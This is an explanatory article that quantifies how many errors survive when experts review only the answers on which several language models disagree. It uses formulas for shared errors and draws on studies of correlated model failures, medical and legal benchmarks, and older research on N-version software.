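# How much error remains when experts review only the answers on which AI models disagree

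## The review rule and where the errors go

Companies, hospitals and research groups use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to answer long lists of similar questions, such as which category a document belongs to, whether a contract contains a certain clause, or which diagnosis fits a description of a patient. The models answer quickly and cheaply, and some of their answers are wrong. An expert can find the errors, but checking every answer may take almost as long as doing the work without the models. A common compromise is to have two or more models answer every question, accept the answers on which they agree without review, and send the expert only the questions on which they differ.

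The rule assumes that models which give the same answer are probably right. They often are, but two models can also make the same mistake, and then the expert never sees it. Working out how much error remains this way takes only counting and a few definitions.

One example comes from auditing. Many listed companies must prepare their accounts under the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), and auditors compare each company's disclosures with hundreds of separate requirements. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as laborious, costly and prone to error. The researchers assembled 20,000 pairs, each made up of one paragraph from the standards and one from a company's financial statements. Three models from different developers (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled every pair according to whether the company's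 paragraph complied with the requirement, did not comply, or concerned something else, as when a rule about leases is paired with a paragraph about revenue. All three models chose the same label for 11,161 pairs, and the finished dataset uses those labels. The other 8,839 pairs went to three junior analysts, who worked without seeing the models' labels and could pass hard cases to two senior specialists. Each analyst had roughly 3,000 pairs to label, compared with more than 6,600 if they had divided the whole set.

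Reviewing only disagreements saves expert hours and directs the remaining ones to items where at least one model is wrong, since two different answers to a question with one right answer cannot both be right. A second model can also help detect errors that the first model makes confidently, when the first model's own uncertainty gives no warning. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) starts from this problem and compares several warning signals on small open models of up to 8 billion parameters. It scores each signal by how reliably it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One signal was whether the second model answered the same question differently. It scored 0.76 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.90 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Asking the second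 model whether the first model's answer was true scored only 0.52 and 0.60.

Those scores come from pairs in which the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the first, so they somewhat overstate how well disagreement reveals errors. Anyone with both models would release the better one's answers, and many of the disagreements would then come from the weaker model's mistakes.

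*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) applies the same idea one step earlier, to the written instructions models follow when labeling data. Several models label the same material, and experts, who have time for only some of the labels, use the disagreements to find the instructions that need revising.

### Five groups of items

Two models, A and B, answer a list of items that each have one right answer. Every item falls into exactly one of five groups. Each group's letter stands for its share of all items, so the five shares add up to 1.

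| Group | Share | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | c | releases the answer |
| Only A wrong | a | sends the item to the expert |
| Only B wrong | b | sends the item to the expert |
| Both wrong, with different answers | w | sends the item to the expert |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | s | releases the answer |

Gorbett and Jana sort their results into four outcomes, one of which covers all cases where both models err. For the review rule, this outcome has to be split into w, where the models give different wrong answers, and s, where they give the same wrong answer, because the expert sees every item in w and none in s.

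The items in the three middle groups are the disputed items; the rest are the agreed items. The disagreement rate, d, is the share of all items that are disputed:

d = a + b + w

A model's error rate, e, is the share of all items that it answers wrongly before any review. Each model has its own:

eA = a + w + s

eB = b + w + s

The share s is the shared error rate. A person holding a single agreed answer will want a different figure, the chance that this particular answer is wrong. That is the agreed-item error rate, r, which counts the same wrong answers against the agreed items alone:

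r = s / (1 − d)

With few disputes the two are nearly equal. With many they part company. If half of all items are disputed, r is twice s.

Two more measures describe what the expert's work achieves, and both depend on whose answers would have gone out without any review. Suppose that they are A's. Flag precision, p, is the share of disputed items on which A's answer is wrong, and so the share of the expert's cases that end in a correction. Error capture is the share of A's errors that fall among the disputed items:

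p = (a + w) / d

error capture = (a + w) / eA = 1 − s / eA

High precision means that the expert seldom reviews an answer that was already right. A rule with high precision can still have low capture, leaving many errors in answers the expert never reviews.

If the expert is always right, every disputed item ends up with a correct answer, and the residual error rate, the share of all items still wrong after review, is exactly s. Spending more hours on the disputed items or using a better expert cannot bring the rate below s. Real experts make mistakes on some disputed items, and these add to the errors that remain.

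### A formula for the shared errors

The shared error rate follows from quantities that are easier to measure. Add the two models' error rates together. An item that only one model got wrong enters the sum once, and an item that both got wrong enters it twice:

eA + eB = a + b + 2w + 2s

Now subtract d, which takes away every disputed item once. What remains is w + 2s. Subtract w as well, halve the result, and the shared errors stand alone:

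s = (eA + eB − d − w) / 2

When an item has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, two wrong models must give the same answer, so w is zero and drops out of the formula. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived this version for yes/no classifiers in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* in 2014. They solved it for the agreement rate, which equals one minus the sum of the two error rates, plus twice the rate at which both models err.

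On items with more options, w can matter a good deal. Two models that get a long calculation wrong may well reach different totals, and the expert then sees the item. Leaving w out of the formula overstates the shared errors by half of w, so s can be no larger than (eA + eB − d) / 2. The disputed items are a share d of the list, so they cannot contain more than d of either model's errors, and s must be at least the worse model's error rate minus d.

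Suppose A errs on 10% of items, B errs on 12%, and they disagree on 8%. Shared errors then make up at least 12 − 8 = 4% of all items and at most (10 + 12 − 8) / 2 = 7%. An organisation that knew its models' error rates from an earlier labelled test, and expected those rates to hold for the new items, could calculate this range before the experts began their review.

### What the disagreement rate shows

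The models' error rates are often unknown, and the disagreement rate d is the only one of these quantities that can be measured without expert labels. But d does set a minimum for the errors. At least one model is wrong on every disputed item, so two models' error rates must add up to at least d, and the worse model must err on at least d/2 of all items. With three models, the worst must err on at least d/3. Akasukpe and colleagues had three models and a disagreement rate of 44.2%, so the worst of them mislabelled at least 14.7% of the pairs.

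For some models, the lower bound on error can be slightly higher. *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) studied yes/no classifiers that one learning method produces from different training samples. It showed that their average error rate is at least (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2, where d is the rate at which they disagree. A disagreement rate of 20% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 11.3%, slightly more than the 10% from simple halving. The inequality also gives an upper bound, but at 20% disagreement it is 88.7%, which is too high to be useful.

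*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes this problem in general terms. If two experts disagree on a test, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every answer, any score from zero to perfect remains possible for them. Counting how often each expert gave each answer adds some information, but this too can only prove that an expert is bad, not that one is good. In one of the paper's examples, two graders, one of them GPT-4, judged 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the better reply or a tie. Their tallies alone proved that at least one grader was right less than about half the time on at least one of the three verdicts.

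Without further information, the disagreement rate d only limits s, the share of items with shared errors, to between 0 and 1 − d. At 0, every agreed answer is right, and at 1 − d, every agreed answer is wrong. Madani and colleagues give the extreme case of a learning method that always produces the same constant answer, so its classifiers never disagree, however often they are wrong.

A less extreme case is more instructive. The table compares two invented pairs of models, each working through 1,000 items.

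| | First invented pair | Second invented pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 700 |
| Only A wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Only B wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0 | 200 |
| Disagreement rate (d) | 10% | 10% |
| Flag precision (p), releasing A | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate of A | 5% | 25% |
| Error capture | 100% | 20% |
| Agreed-item error rate (r) | 0% | 22.2% |

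For either pair, an expert reviews 100 disputed items and finds A wrong on 50 of them and B wrong on the other 50. Yet the finished list has no errors with the first pair and 200 with the second, more than one in five of the answers that nobody checked. Even after a perfect review, the expert can't tell which situation applies, because the disputed items can be used to count a, b and w but not s. Finding s requires some evidence about the agreed items, for instance from checking a random few.

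Adding more models is also not enough by itself to determine their error rates from how often they agree. Platanios and colleagues show that for yes/no items, the observed agreement rates of N models always give N fewer equations than there are unknown error rates. Three models are enough if they err independently and do better than chance, but that is a strong condition.

Older experiments offer some reassurance, though perhaps less than first appears. Madani and colleagues found that disagreement did not tend to underestimate error greatly for the classifiers they tried, although in theory it could. But when they drew the training examples at random, their estimate was still too low on every dataset, even though they had trained the two classifiers in each pair on separate halves of the data. Language models are less independent than those classifiers because they learn in similar ways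 and so make some of the same mistakes, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for models that judge other models' work.

Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, consider a neural network trained twice on the same data from different random starting points. The two copies could in principle disagree on anything from none of the items to twice their error rate, but in practice the disagreement rate was remarkably close to the error rate. This helps with estimating e without labels, but it is discouraging for the review rule. With both error rates and d all equal to e, the formula gives s = (e − w) / 2, so on yes/no items the copies would share half of their errors, and the expert would not see them. On items with more options the share would be smaller, because w can be above zero. Two copies of one network are an unfavourable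 pairing, and models from different developers may do better.

### From errors caught to errors left

Suppose that someone does know, from a labelled test, what share of the released model's errors the disputed items contain. The error rate among the unreviewed answers follows at once. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove the relation as an exact identity, here in the notation used above:

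r = e × (1 − error capture) / (1 − d)

The identity can be proved by counting errors. Out of N items, the released model gets eN wrong. The expert sees a share of those errors equal to the error capture, so (1 − error capture) × eN errors remain, all among the (1 − d)N items the expert did not see. Dividing the number of remaining errors by the number of unseen items cancels N and gives the identity. Since e × (1 − error capture) equals s, this agrees with the definition r = s / (1 − d).

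Gulati and Wunder studied a different way to choose items for review, which gives each answer of a single model a confidence score and reviews the lowest-scoring 5%, say. The count doesn't depend on how the items were chosen, so the identity also holds for a rule that picks the items on which two models differ. The one practical difference is that a reviewer with a score can decide how much to review, whereas under the disagreement rule the models' answers determine d.

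The identity also gives a test of whether disagreement is useful for choosing which items to review. A reviewer who picks a share d of the items at random will, on average, catch the same share d of the errors and leave the unreviewed answers with the same error rate as the whole list. Disagreement helps only to the extent that error capture exceeds d. If 20% of items are disputed and they contain 20% of the errors, reviewing them catches no more errors than reviewing a random 20% would on average.

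Gulati and Wunder warn against treating error capture and r as separate evidence, because under the identity each determines the other once e and d are fixed. A vendor who advertises both a high share of errors caught and a low error rate among the unreviewed answers is therefore reporting the same finding twice.

They add that the same improvement in capture reduces r more where errors are common, because the reduction is proportional to e / (1 − d). Their results on GSM8K, with 5% of answers reviewed, illustrate this. For Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that erred on 6.1% of the problems, replacing the model's own judgment with a detector that reads its internal activity raised error capture by 22.5 percentage points and lowered the error rate among unreviewed answers by 1.44 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that erred on 17.8%, the detector raised capture by only 10.7 points but lowered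 the error rate among unreviewed answers by 2.01 points.

### An example with 321 medical questions

*A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports everything needed to fill in the five groups for two models. The team used sample questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the country. Each question has four to six options, one of which is best. The team removed the questions that required looking at an image and put the remaining 321 to five models in February and March 2025. The two models used here are DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's o1 pro.

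R1 answered 297 questions correctly and 24 incorrectly, while o1 pro answered 253 correctly and 68 incorrectly. They chose the same option on 257 questions, and that option was right on 244 and wrong on 13. On the 64 disputed questions, R1 was right 53 times and o1 pro 9 times. On the other 2, they chose different wrong options.

| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 244 |
| Only R1 wrong | 9 |
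| Only o1 pro wrong | 53 |
| Both wrong, different options | 2 |
| Both wrong, same option | 13 |
| Total | 321 |

The formula works with counts as well as with shares, and it gives the right number of shared errors:

(24 + 68 − 64 − 2) / 2 = 13

Suppose a clinic releases R1's answers but has a doctor settle the disputed questions, with the official answer key standing in for a doctor who is never wrong. The doctor reviews 64 questions, or 20% of the list. R1's answer is right on 53 of them and wrong on 11, a flag precision of 17%. Correcting those 11 removes 46% of R1's 24 errors. The other 13 errors (54%) are among the agreed answers, which are released without review.

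The identity also gives r, the error rate among the answers that no doctor looked at. R1's error rate across all answers is 7.5%, error capture is 45.8% and d is 19.9%, so r = 0.075 × 0.542 / 0.801, or about 5.1%. This matches the count of 13 wrong answers out of 257.

Disagreement between the models did point towards R1's errors, but more than half of those errors were on questions where the models agreed. R1 erred on 17.2% of the disputed questions and 5.1% of the agreed ones. The 64 disputed questions contained 11 of its errors, whereas 64 questions picked at random would have contained about five on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Zhou and colleagues were less convinced that the second model helped. They compared the 94.9% accuracy on agreed questions with R1's 92.5% on the whole list, found no statistically significant difference, and concluded that R1's own strength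 accounted for most of the accuracy on the agreed questions. That comparison is a weak test because the agreed questions make up four fifths of the whole list.

Flag precision and error capture depend heavily on which model's answers are released. If the clinic had released o1 pro's answers, the same doctor reviewing the same 64 questions would have made 55 corrections. Flag precision would have been 86% instead of 17%, and error capture 81% instead of 46%. The finished list would still have been identical, with the same 13 errors, because the two models gave the same wrong option on those questions. A weak released model makes the review look productive, so error capture is hard to interpret without also knowing s.

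These percentages should not be applied to a current system, because both models are old, the set is small, and the questions are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Even for these two models, the estimates are quite uncertain because the counts are small. Zhou and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 97.0% for accuracy on the agreed questions, which means a range of 3.0% to 8.5% for r. The same method gives a range of roughly 28% to 65% for error capture, based on 11 of 24 errors caught.

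The overlap between the two models' errors is harder to attribute to small counts. If the models had erred independently, both would have been wrong on about five questions (24 × 68 / 321). Both were wrong on 15, and on 13 of those they chose the same wrong option from at least three.

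## Why models give the same wrong answer, and how often

The shared error rate is the product of two others: the share of items on which both models fail (the joint failure rate), and the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer (the match rate). In the medical example these were 4.7% and 87%:

s = joint failure rate × match rate = 15/321 × 13/15 = 13/321, or about 4.0%

The models got the same question wrong about three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When they did, they chose the same wrong answer at least two and a half times as often as they would have by picking randomly among the wrong options. These two ratios multiply, so the models gave the same wrong answer nearly eight times as often as chance would predict.

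Percentages from studies of shared errors are hard to compare because the studies divide by different totals. The same 13 errors are 87% of the questions on which both models failed, 17% of those on which at least one failed, and 5% of the agreed answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which compares 700 pairs of models on graduate science questions, divides by the number of questions on which at least one model failed. Most other studies report match rates, which don't show how often both models fail.

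### Hard items defeat both models

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some safety-critical systems ran two programs that separate teams had written to the same requirements. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes several of these systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Around Gothenburg, the Swedish railways switched signals to red when their two programs gave different results. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever both agreed, just as a review limited to disagreements accepts every answer on which the models agree. These schemes depended on separately written programs rarely failing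 together.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. Their model assigns each input its own chance of making such a program fail. Inputs with a high chance tend to make several programs fail at once, even if the programmers had no contact.

A hypothetical list of 1,000 items shows how large the effect can be. Each of two models has a 2.5% chance of error on each of 800 easy items and a 40% chance on each of 200 hard ones. On average, each model gets 20 easy items and 80 hard ones wrong, an overall error rate of 10%. If the models fail independently on each item, both fail on an average of 800 × 0.025² = 0.5 easy items and 200 × 0.4² = 32 hard ones. The joint failure rate is therefore 3.25%, whereas multiplying the two overall error rates would give 1%.

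The difference between 3.25% and 1% is the variance of the items' difficulty, which measures how widely the chance of failure varies from one item to the next. A variance can't be negative, so if the same items are hard for both models, they fail together at least as often as independent models would. If different items are hard for each model, they can fail together less often than that. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case and finds that programs written by deliberately different methods are less likely to fail together.

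The error correlation, ρ, puts this tendency on a standard scale. For two models with the same error rate e,

joint failure rate = e² + ρ × e(1 − e)

At ρ = 0 the models err independently, and at ρ = 1 they err on exactly the same items. The invented list has a ρ of 0.25.

Knight and Leveson tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs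 eight of the 27 failed together. In a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog, the researchers reject independence at the 99% confidence level because joint failures were so common. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

The experiment counted how often versions failed on the same input, whether or not their outputs matched. A version failed if any of its 241 results differed from the reference, so two versions could fail together with different outputs, and comparing them would have caught this. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program.

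### Error correlation among current models

Language models have more in common than those students did. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of four easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

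Choosing models from different developers reduced the correlation only a little. In Chen's data, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of 0.53 on the easier tests and 0.40 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.46 and 0.38 for pairs from different developers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found a similar pattern across five mathematics and science tests. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) had an average error correlation of 0.47, and three Qwen models of different sizes had 0.52. Repeated answers from a single model had 0.68, so asking the same model twice is a much weaker check than asking two models.

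Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation among models acting as judges, each choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Six leading models chose correctly 89% of the time on one standard set. Pairs from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. With only two possible verdicts, every joint failure is a shared error, so the formula gives s directly for two judges that each err 11% of the time:

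s = 0.11² + 0.42 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 5.3%

Nearly half of either judge's errors would therefore go out unreviewed.

The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one (a model whose files anyone can download) was only 0.07. Pairing them can reduce shared errors, but the smaller model is also less accurate, and its extra mistakes create disagreements. When error rates differ, the first term of the formula becomes eA × eB, and the last becomes ρ × √(eA(1 − eA) × eB(1 − eB)). As a made-up example, suppose the smaller model errs 25% of the time. Shared errors then fall from 5.3% to 3.7%, while the disagreement rate rises from 11% to 29%.

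Using more compute on the same model doesn't remove this kind of error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities and separated each answer's error into two parts. One part varied randomly, with almost no correlation between attempts (−0.01 to 0.03), so averaging removed it. The other was each model's average error on the item, which had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 between models after corrections for a few extreme quantities. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

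### Why the wrong answers match

Models that get the same question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses answers from two public leaderboards. On the first, run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. The second, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Two wrong models chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

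Kim and colleagues found higher match rates between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Stanford's. Some pairs matched far more often than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, both failed on about 22% of the Stanford questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those.

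Models give the same wrong answer partly because of the options they choose from. Exam writers make wrong options plausible, and an option that misleads one model is likely to mislead another. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the questions too, GPT-4o still strongly favoured some options over others, so its choices must have depended partly on how the options were worded.

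Legal questions offer clearer examples of why models choose the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", models tended to pick a specific, plausible-sounding option instead. Other questions depended on a recent court ruling missing from the models' training data, or on a document that the researchers had not supplied.

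Manrique and colleagues don't give the formula behind the 87%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models would give the same wrong answer less often, perhaps around 76% of the time (0.87²). The average would also be too high if it included questions that only one model failed, because each of those would count as 100% agreement.

Models also tend to give the same wrong answer to questions about images, even when the models are small. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested two small open models and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano on 1,500 questions with four options. When two of the models were wrong on the same question, they picked the same option in 64% to 74% of cases. To estimate how often answers would match by chance, the researchers shuffled them to pair one model's answer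 with another model's answer to a different question, and 26% to 27% matched. That baseline is a little low, because there are only three wrong options per question, so two wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The measured rates are still about twice that.

Recent models repeat each other's mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two cheaper classifiers, all grading written work against fixed criteria. On the errors each classifier made most confidently, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error of one classifier and 86.5% repeated that of the other. If the errors were independent, about half would have done so. Confident errors are an unfavourable sample, and some of the agreement may reflect a grading convention that the human raters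 used but never wrote down. Even so, a second opinion would be most useful on these errors, and the language models rarely corrected them.

### Multiple choice and open answers

The answer format affects both how often two models are wrong on the same question and how often their wrong answers match. A multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong answers. An open-ended question allows far more, so two models that are both wrong are much less likely to give the same answer.

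*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measures how often wrong answers match when the answers are open-ended. Language models turned ordinary descriptions of programs into formal specifications, which are exact logical statements of what a program should do. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in only 25% of cases on one set of programming tasks and 10% on a harder set, even though the same model had written both. Having the model write each specification in a different formal language reduced those rates to 22% and 6%. This is a small example of an effect in the older theory, where deliberately using different methods reduces joint failures.

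Open answers have a disadvantage too, because models can't eliminate options or guess the right one. Chen asked models for free-form answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that normally come with four options. All the models failed on 12.7% of the questions, and such failures were much rarer when the models had options. An open format therefore tends to produce more joint failures but fewer matching answers, and which effect is larger for the review rule depends on the task.

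An organisation may also decide what counts as a match. If two models estimate a cost as 4.1 and 4.3 million, the item goes to the expert under a rule that requires identical figures, but is accepted without review under one that allows a 10% difference. A wider tolerance saves review time but makes it more likely that two models that are wrong in the same direction will count as agreeing.

| Items | Match rate when both are wrong | Random choice |
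|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 100% | 100% |
| Medical questions, 4 to 6 options (Zhou and colleagues) | 87% | 20–33% |
| Image questions, 4 options (Degtiarev and colleagues) | 64–74% | 33% |
| General knowledge, 4 options (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| General knowledge, mostly 10 options (Kim and colleagues) | 42% | 13% |
| Formal specifications, same model and language (*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*) | 10–25% | near 0% |

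Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. Bradley examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. For six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions on which every readable answer was the same but differed from the key, which they treated as candidates for human checking. Key errors matter less in ordinary comparisons of two or three models. The study of small models' estimates flagged 5.5% of its reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

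### A formula for any number of models

Liu derives a formula that combines the two causes for any number of models, M. It assumes that the models have the same error rate e and that each pair has the same error correlation ρ. It also uses the attractor rate, q, the chance that a model which errs gives the particular wrong answer that other erring models tend to give. (Liu writes this rate as s.) The shared error rate is

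s = q^M × e × (ek + 1)/(k + 1) × (ek + 2)/(k + 2) × …, where k = 1/ρ − 1

The part after q^M is the probability that all M models are wrong. It has one factor for each model, so with two models the last factor is (ek + 1)/(k + 1). The number k describes how evenly difficulty is spread across items. When ρ is close to 0, k is very large, all items are about equally hard, and each factor is close to e. When ρ is close to 1, k is close to 0, and nearly every item is either easy for all the models or too hard for all of them.

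With e = 10% and ρ = 0.47, the average that Liu measured, k is about 1.13. The first model has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the probability that the second is also wrong is (0.113 + 1)/(1.128 + 1), or 52%. If both are wrong, the third has a 68% chance of being wrong, and if all three are wrong, the fourth has a 75% chance. The probability rises each time because each failure makes it more likely that the item is hard. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all the models are wrong, and if they are, q^M is the chance that they all give the same wrong answer.

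| Models that must agree | All wrong | Shared error rate, q = 0.7 | Shared error rate, q = 0.9 | Disagreement rate, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 19.4% |

Two independent models with q = 0.7 would share errors on 0.5% of items, so by this formula four correlated models share slightly more errors than two independent ones. The last column shows how adding models increases the expert's workload under the same assumptions. A third model would send another 4.4% of items to the expert and remove errors from 1.35% of all items. About three in ten of the newly disputed items would contain an error shared by the first two models, compared with 2.9% of all the items on which those two agreed.

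Each erring model independently picks the attractor with probability q, so two of them match with probability q², which is 49% for q = 0.7 and 81% for q = 0.9. Kim and colleagues' match rates of 42% and 60% correspond to a q of about 0.65 and 0.77, and the rates on the image questions correspond to a q between 0.80 and 0.86. The measured rates for two models on multiple-choice questions therefore mostly fall between the table's two columns. The formula ignores matches on less popular wrong answers, but with four options and q = 0.7, these would raise the match rate only from 49% to about 53%.

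### How the formula compares with Liu's tests

Liu ran the four models from different developers on seven tests. The published results give the share of questions on which all four agreed and how often the agreed answer was right, which is enough to calculate s and r (the agreed-item error rate).

| Test | All four agree | Shared error rate (s), measured | Shared error rate (s), predicted | Agreed-item error rate (r) |
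|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 93.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 85.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad mathematics | 53.4% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| AIME 2024, high-school competition | 33.3% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| AIME 2025, high-school competition | 20.0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 13.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 23.1% |
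| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 48.0% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 29.8% |

The GPQA results show why s alone can mislead. The models agreed on only 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those agreed answers were marked wrong. Those six are 3.0% of all questions but 23% of the agreed answers.

Liu reports that the predictions missed the measured shared error rate by 0.9 percentage points on average. That is a sizable error because most of the rates are below 4%, and on OlympiadBench the true rate was nearly twice the prediction. The predictions come from an extended formula with several attractors. The simple version above predicted 41.1% for MMLU-Pro, almost three times the measured rate. The extended formula replaces q^M with the sum of the attractors' rates, each raised to the power M. Additional attractors can only make that sum larger, so the improvement must come from a lower rate for the main one.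 Liu's figures imply a main rate of about 0.96 in the simple version and give 0.75 in the extended one. With four models, even a modest error in q has a large effect on s, so anyone using the formula needs to measure q carefully.

Liu also read the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two were grading mistakes. In one, the models gave the two correct pH values in a sentence, while the key had only the numbers. In the other, they wrote "1, 2, and 4" and the key had "1, 2, 4". The other four errors came from shared habits. All the models gave a chemical energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram, and matched a line in an astronomical spectrum to its most familiar source. They also made the same assumption when counting a particle's turns in an accelerator, answering 2,500 instead of 3,536, and left out the same details of a molecule's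 three-dimensional structure. Without the two grading mistakes, the shared error rate on GPQA falls to 2.0% and r to about 15%.

The larger problem is that these models' scores are implausibly low. The four models' most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA and 46% of MMLU-Pro, whereas Chen measured Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, at 85% on a smaller sample of MMLU-Pro. Liu describes grading the multiple-choice tests by option letter, but the GPQA reference answers that Liu quotes are free text, so the models probably never saw the options. On AIME, the four reached 70% for 2024 and 43% for 2025. Liu doesn't state whether the models used extended reasoning or how long their answers could be, and a lack of extended reasoning or a short length limit could have lowered the scores. A different panel that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking reached 90% on the 2024 questions.

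The GPQA result is therefore best read as a measurement of open answers, with some right answers marked wrong because of their wording. The same strictness would make models appear to disagree when they had only phrased an answer differently, which may be why all four agreed so rarely. The 14.3% for MMLU-Pro is not a usable estimate for current models. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally gets 15% of the questions wrong, the other three would have to repeat nearly all of its mistakes to reach that figure. In Chen's sample of 200 questions, all 15 models failed on only 3.0%. Four models would all fail more often than fifteen, but they are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer on about five times as many questions.

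The zeros for AIME are weak evidence for a different reason. All four models agreed on only 16 of the 60 questions, 30 from each year. Even if 17% of agreed answers were wrong in the long run, a sample of 16 would contain no wrong answers about one time in twenty. The error correlation of 0.47 is better supported, because Chen and Hossain and colleagues found similar values with other models and tests.

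### What a third or fourth model adds

Requiring a third model to agree can only lower the shared error rate, but it's hard to predict by how much. Chen proves that with three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail. For example, three models could each err on 10% of items, with every pair failing together on 5%, which gives each pair an error correlation of 0.44. If every error is shared by exactly two models, the three never all fail together, and the third model exposes every shared error of the first two. If the joint failures all fall on the same 5% of items, the third model may expose none. Liu's formula gives a figure between these extremes only because it assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution.

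Chen's measurements suggest that real models can be closer to the bad case than a standard statistical model implies. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models failed. A common method of extrapolating from pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, so the observed rate was about two and a half times the prediction. It would be wrong to multiply the figures in the table above by this ratio, because it is uncertain with only 17 such problems and the method assumes a different spread of difficulty from Liu's.

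Differences in attractor strength between items have a similar effect. The formula uses one q for all items, but on some items nearly all errors fall on one wrong answer, while on others they are spread over many. In a made-up example, q is 1.0 on half of the items and 0.4 on the rest, so the average is still 0.7. With the same 10% error rate and correlation of 0.47, the shared error rate rises from 2.6% to 3.0% for two models and from 0.6% to 1.4% for four. Extra models expose scattered mistakes, but they help little on items where every model that errs gives the same answer.

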